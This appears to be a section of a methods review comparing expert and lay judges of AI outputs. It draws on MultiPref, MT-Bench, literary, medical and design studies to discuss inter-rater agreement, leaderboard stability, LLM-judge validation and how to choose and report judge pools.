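MultiPref allows a direct comparison because two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of its 10,461 items. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), an expert was someone with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, and the judges came from a pool of 227 people. Agreement among them was low, and Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for the whole collection.

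Jha found that the two experts judging an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, but gave no matching figure for crowdworkers. The experts agreed on about 5,220 items, and the crowdworkers also agreed with each other on 2,885 (55%) of these. The crowdworkers probably agreed less often on the items that divided the experts, which would put their overall rate below 55%. That rate could be close to the experts' 49.9% or well under it, so these data don't show which group agreed more.

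On 2,885 items, the judges within each group agreed with one another. The experts' label (A, B or tie) differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these items. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group declared a tie while the other picked a winner on 14.4%. These 2,885 items were probably easier than average. Including the rest requires a rule for assigning one label to a pair of judges who disagreed, and the share of items with opposite winners then ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule.

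Some of these reversals would occur even if all four judges came from the same pool. Suppose all judges recognise the better answer on the same quarter of the items and choose at random between A, B and a tie on the rest. Two judges then agree on half of the items, as MultiPref's experts did. Among items where two pairs of such judges each agree internally, the pairs give different labels on about 17% and choose opposite winners on about 6%. Jha does not report such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise.

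The judges in a second collection, MT-Bench, were the researchers who built it and experts they recruited, so neither group was a crowd. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed on 30.5%, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Two groups can evidently differ this much without one being expert and the other lay, which is another reason for caution in attributing such differences to expertise.

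### Effects on rankings and LLM judges

MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers judged them. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. MT-Bench's ranking of six models was also the same for both groups.

A longer leaderboard would be less stable, because more models in the same range of win rates leave smaller gaps between them. Jha estimates the chance that at least one model would change rank if the researchers switched groups, assuming the models are evenly spaced.

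| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These are rough estimates. MultiPref's models were not evenly spaced, and two were only 0.8 points apart. Jha calculates a 38% chance that this pair alone would swap places, and applying the same calculation to all five gaps gives about a 60% chance that some model would change rank. Resampling the items instead gave 28%. The two methods disagree, but a leaderboard with many closely scored models is clearly more likely to change.

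Individual verdicts matter more when researchers use them to check an LLM judge. Jha tested three LLM judges on a sample of MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts.

| LLM judge | Matched experts | Matched crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The table covers only items on which the LLM judge gave the same answer with the outputs in either order. Across all sampled items, the crowdworkers' advantage was between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the three models the interval reached zero. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not test this.

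In two other comparisons, LLM judges agreed more with experts than with non-experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) finds that two LLM judges were closer to SummEval's experts than to its crowdworkers on three of four qualities. For consistency, alpha was 0.65 between one of these models and the experts, but −0.35 between the crowdworkers and the experts. In the study of replies to people in distress, the LLM judges' agreement was 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average scores and 0.30 to 0.42 with the lay raters'. The judges in both studies scored specific qualities, while the MultiPref result concerns an overall preference. That may explain why the MultiPref result differs, though the studies also used different models and texts.

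### When expertise changes the verdict

The writers and general readers in the literary study reached opposite verdicts. Chakrabarty and colleagues first gave general-purpose models written instructions and sample passages. Their odds ratios imply that the writers judged the AI excerpt better written about 27% of the time, compared with about 57% for general readers.

The writers may have been reacting to signs of AI writing. The more confidently detection software classified an excerpt as AI-written, the less often the writers chose it, and this tendency was much weaker among general readers. Part of the effect came from clichés, which a trained reader could reasonably penalise without considering who wrote them. The writers also had a connection to the human excerpts, since the same 28 people had written them, although nobody judged their own.

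The writers' and general readers' verdicts moved closer together when the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works. The writers then preferred the AI excerpt for quality 58% of the time, and the general readers 70% of the time. Detection software classified 3% of these excerpts as AI-written, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. Loyalty to human writers therefore can't fully explain the first result, unless the writers could no longer tell which excerpts were human.

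Experts and laypeople have also disagreed about medical advice. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep with answers from sleep specialists. Laypeople found ChatGPT more helpful and professionals found the specialists more helpful, but both groups considered ChatGPT more empathetic.

Experience within a profession may matter less. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians at every level of clinical experience ranked answers from two language models above answers from other physicians. A junior doctor already has much of the knowledge that patients lack, so this result is consistent with the sleep study.

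### Whether experts are more accurate

A difference in verdicts does not show which group is right. Researchers can test accuracy more directly by asking judges to find specific faults, although they usually need experts to say where the faults are.

In the study by Chi and colleagues, both trained raters marked 30 instances in which a chatbot endorsed the user's own view of events. The lay raters' majority verdict matched theirs in 18 of these, or 60%, with an interval of 42% to 75%. When both trained raters found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters also found replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed users' views more often. Those helpfulness ratings aren't necessarily mistaken, because endorsement is sometimes appropriate, but someone relying on them wouldn't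 learn that the two styles differed in how often they endorsed users' views.

Experts do not always find more errors than less experienced judges. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert assessed physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medication.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers | Found errors in physicians' answers |
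|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert reported the most errors, but the beginner reported more in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did. There was only one evaluator at each level, so these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their expertise. A longer list of errors could also include false alarms. The evaluators agreed much more on which answer was better (alpha = 0.943) than on whether an answer contained an error (alpha = 0.486).

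Lay judges can do well when the text they are judging contains the answer. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) asked crowdworkers what relationship a sentence stated between two biomedical terms. On the 20 sentences where all three experts had agreed, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs every time. On the 40 where only two experts had agreed, it matched the published answer 23 times, and the crowdworkers disagreed with each other much more.

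When experts choose the answer they prefer overall, they can miss problems that members of their profession recognise when asked about them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by clinicians who did not know which model had written each answer. Clinicians also scored answers on separate scales, including some for safety. The paper concludes that the preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety.

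One reason may be that clinicians also respond to presentation. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each pair of answers, but formatting such as bold type and lists still influenced their choices. The paper warns that they could prefer persuasive answers that are wrong. Presentation similarly influenced the lawyers who favoured longer answers. Asking experts to mark errors is therefore a better test of accuracy than asking which answer they prefer, and makes fuller use of their knowledge.

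### Why expertise can raise or lower agreement

Experts agree with each other more than lay judges do when they notice a fault that lay judges miss. Suppose one of two answers recommends a dangerous dose. Lay judges spot the error 30% of the time and otherwise pick at random. Each then chooses the safe answer 65% of the time, and two of them agree 54.5% of the time. If experts spot the error 90% of the time, those figures rise to 95% and 90.5%. When the answers are randomly labelled A and B, alpha is 0.09 for the lay judges and 0.81 for the experts.

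Shared criteria also increase agreement. James notes that experts in fields such as law can apply specialised concepts consistently and resolve ambiguities that others may misread. Lawyers and laypeople may both notice that a contract clause is vague, but lawyers are more likely to agree on whether the vagueness matters. James also warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias.

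Expertise lowers agreement when a field has competing schools. Suppose half of a pool of editors learned to value spare prose and the other half ornate prose, and each editor picks the excerpt in their preferred style 90% of the time. Two editors from the same school agree on 82% of pairs, for an alpha of 0.64. Two from different schools agree on only 18%, and editors drawn at random from the pool agree half the time, for an alpha of 0. Readers with no such training might agree more, perhaps because most of them like whichever excerpt is easier to read.

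Experts may also see distinctions that lay judges don't. If two web pages both look professional to most people, a designer might notice that one has better spacing and the other a clearer menu. Designers then have to decide which matters more, and they may not agree.

### The Human Creativity Benchmark

The best recent evidence on disagreement among professionals comes from design. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people from 13 countries through Contra, a network of independent creative workers. The recruits judged AI-made work in their own fields: desktop apps, website landing pages, brand images, advertising images and product videos.

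The prompts followed three phases of a project: exploring possible directions (*ideation*), developing one of them (*mockup*) and making specific corrections to a nearly finished design (*refinement*). Four models responded to each prompt, and each judge chose the output they preferred in each of the six possible pairs. The researchers hid the models' names and randomised the order. Judges also rated every output from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

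Hopkins and colleagues report a separate alpha for each model in each field and phase. Choices between two models can't produce an alpha for a single model, so these figures presumably measure agreement on the ratings. The table gives the average of the four models' alphas, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Field | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop apps | 0.21 (−0.07 to 0.57) | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.24) |
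| Landing pages | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.08) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.17) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.21) |
| Brand images | 0.23 (0.05 to 0.59) | 0.33 (0.04 to 0.77) | 0.18 (−0.03 to 0.35) |
| Advertising images | 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.48) | 0.06 (−0.13 to 0.18) | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| Product videos | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.23 (0.07 to 0.50) | 0.24 (−0.04 to 0.42) |

Only one of the 60 alphas is above 0.667, and 12 are negative. But each is based on about six prompts, so the differences between them may be mostly luck. An alpha for one model also depends on how much that model's outputs vary in quality. If its landing pages are all about equally good, judges can't agree on which are better, and alpha will be low even if every judge would rank that model above another.

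Kendall's *W* is more useful for comparing models because it is based on rankings. For advertising images, it rose from 0.345 in ideation to 0.436 in mockup and 0.549 in refinement. With five judges, that means the average correlation between two judges' rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.44. Over the same phases, comments about typography grew from 3% of mentions to about 34%. This shift probably helped the judges agree, because faults such as illegible text are easy to check.

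For landing pages, by contrast, agreement fell after the first stage. *W* was 0.484 in ideation, 0.293 in mockup and 0.333 in refinement. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.36 in ideation to 0.17 in refinement. By refinement, all four models produced working pages, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4, and the judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. This fits the idea that experts agree in rejecting faulty work but disagree about work that is good enough.

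Hopkins and colleagues argue that such disagreement reflects real differences in taste and that researchers should preserve it. That is plausible for the landing pages, but the judges did not repeat their judgements, so the study can't separate lasting tastes from changes of mind. It also had no lay judges, so it doesn't show whether professionals agree with each other more or less than their clients would.

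### Replaceable judges

Krippendorff requires that researchers be able to replace their judges freely, which is difficult when few people are qualified. If a study uses the only three specialists in a rare disease, its alpha measures how well those three agree, and there is no larger pool the result could apply to. That may be enough if the same three will make all the later judgements, as on a hospital's review board, but the alpha is not evidence that another hospital would reach the same verdicts.

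A small panel can also miss a division within a profession. In the example above with two schools of editors, a panel of two has a 50% chance of coming from the same school, which gives an alpha of about 0.64. If the two editors come from different schools, alpha is about −0.64. The chance that all the editors come from one school is 25% for a panel of three and 6% for a panel of five. Recruiting through one department or one person's contacts makes a one-school panel much more likely. Both trained raters in the study by Chi and colleagues came from the same university's counselling programme, so their agreement may partly reflect what they were taught there.

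Researchers can reduce the problem by asking whether the task needs such rare expertise. A general physician with the relevant guidelines might check a drug dose as well as a specialist, and would be much easier to replace. If the task does need specialists, one or two from other institutions could judge a sample of the items. Their disagreement with the original panel would be informative even if there were too few of them to estimate alpha precisely.

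Krippendorff requires that others be able to repeat the judges' training. This is easy when the training is a common qualification, such as a degree in creative writing, because another team could recruit from the thousands of people who have one. It is harder when the study's own researchers trained the judges in a two-day workshop. Others could reproduce more of the workshop if the researchers published the instructions, the practice items and the decisions about difficult cases.

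### Choosing and describing a judge pool

Which judges are suitable depends on what the researchers will use the verdicts to decide. Krippendorff wants judges to represent the people who will act on the data, who, for medical advice, may include both doctors and patients. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate different aspects of the same AI answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians rated qualities including accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed.

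The same approach works for other purposes.

| Decision | Suitable judges and task |
|---|---|
| Whether a system gives safe medical advice | Clinicians in the relevant field, marking errors with access to sources |
| Whether patients can follow the advice | Patients with a range of reading abilities, explaining what they would do |
| Which of two stories will sell better | People who buy that kind of book, choosing the one they prefer |
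| Which of two stories suits a literary magazine | Editors from several magazines, choosing the one they would publish |
| Which chatbot tone to use by default | A broad sample of the chatbot's users |

The word "experts" doesn't adequately describe a study's judges. In MultiPref it meant people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, which may not help someone judge whether an answer about necklaces is too long. A study should state what qualified its judges, where the researchers recruited them, how many there were, what training they received, and whether they had any connection to the researchers or the systems. The literary study is a good model. It names several of the writers' programmes, gives the rates of pay, and reports that the general readers were native-born residents of the United States or Britain with college degrees and a perfect acceptance record on the recruitment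 site.

Jha recommends that studies reporting how often an LLM judge agrees with people name the pool those people came from, and keep each person's verdicts instead of only the majority's. Other researchers can then use the individual verdicts to compare groups, as Jha did with MultiPref.

Studies that use both experts and lay judges should report each group's results separately. In the first part of the literary study, three writers and 19 general readers judged each pair. The writers preferred the human excerpts by almost three to one, while the general readers preferred the AI ones. Combining all their votes would give the AI excerpts a win rate for quality of about 53%, which would wrongly suggest that the judges barely distinguished them from the human ones.
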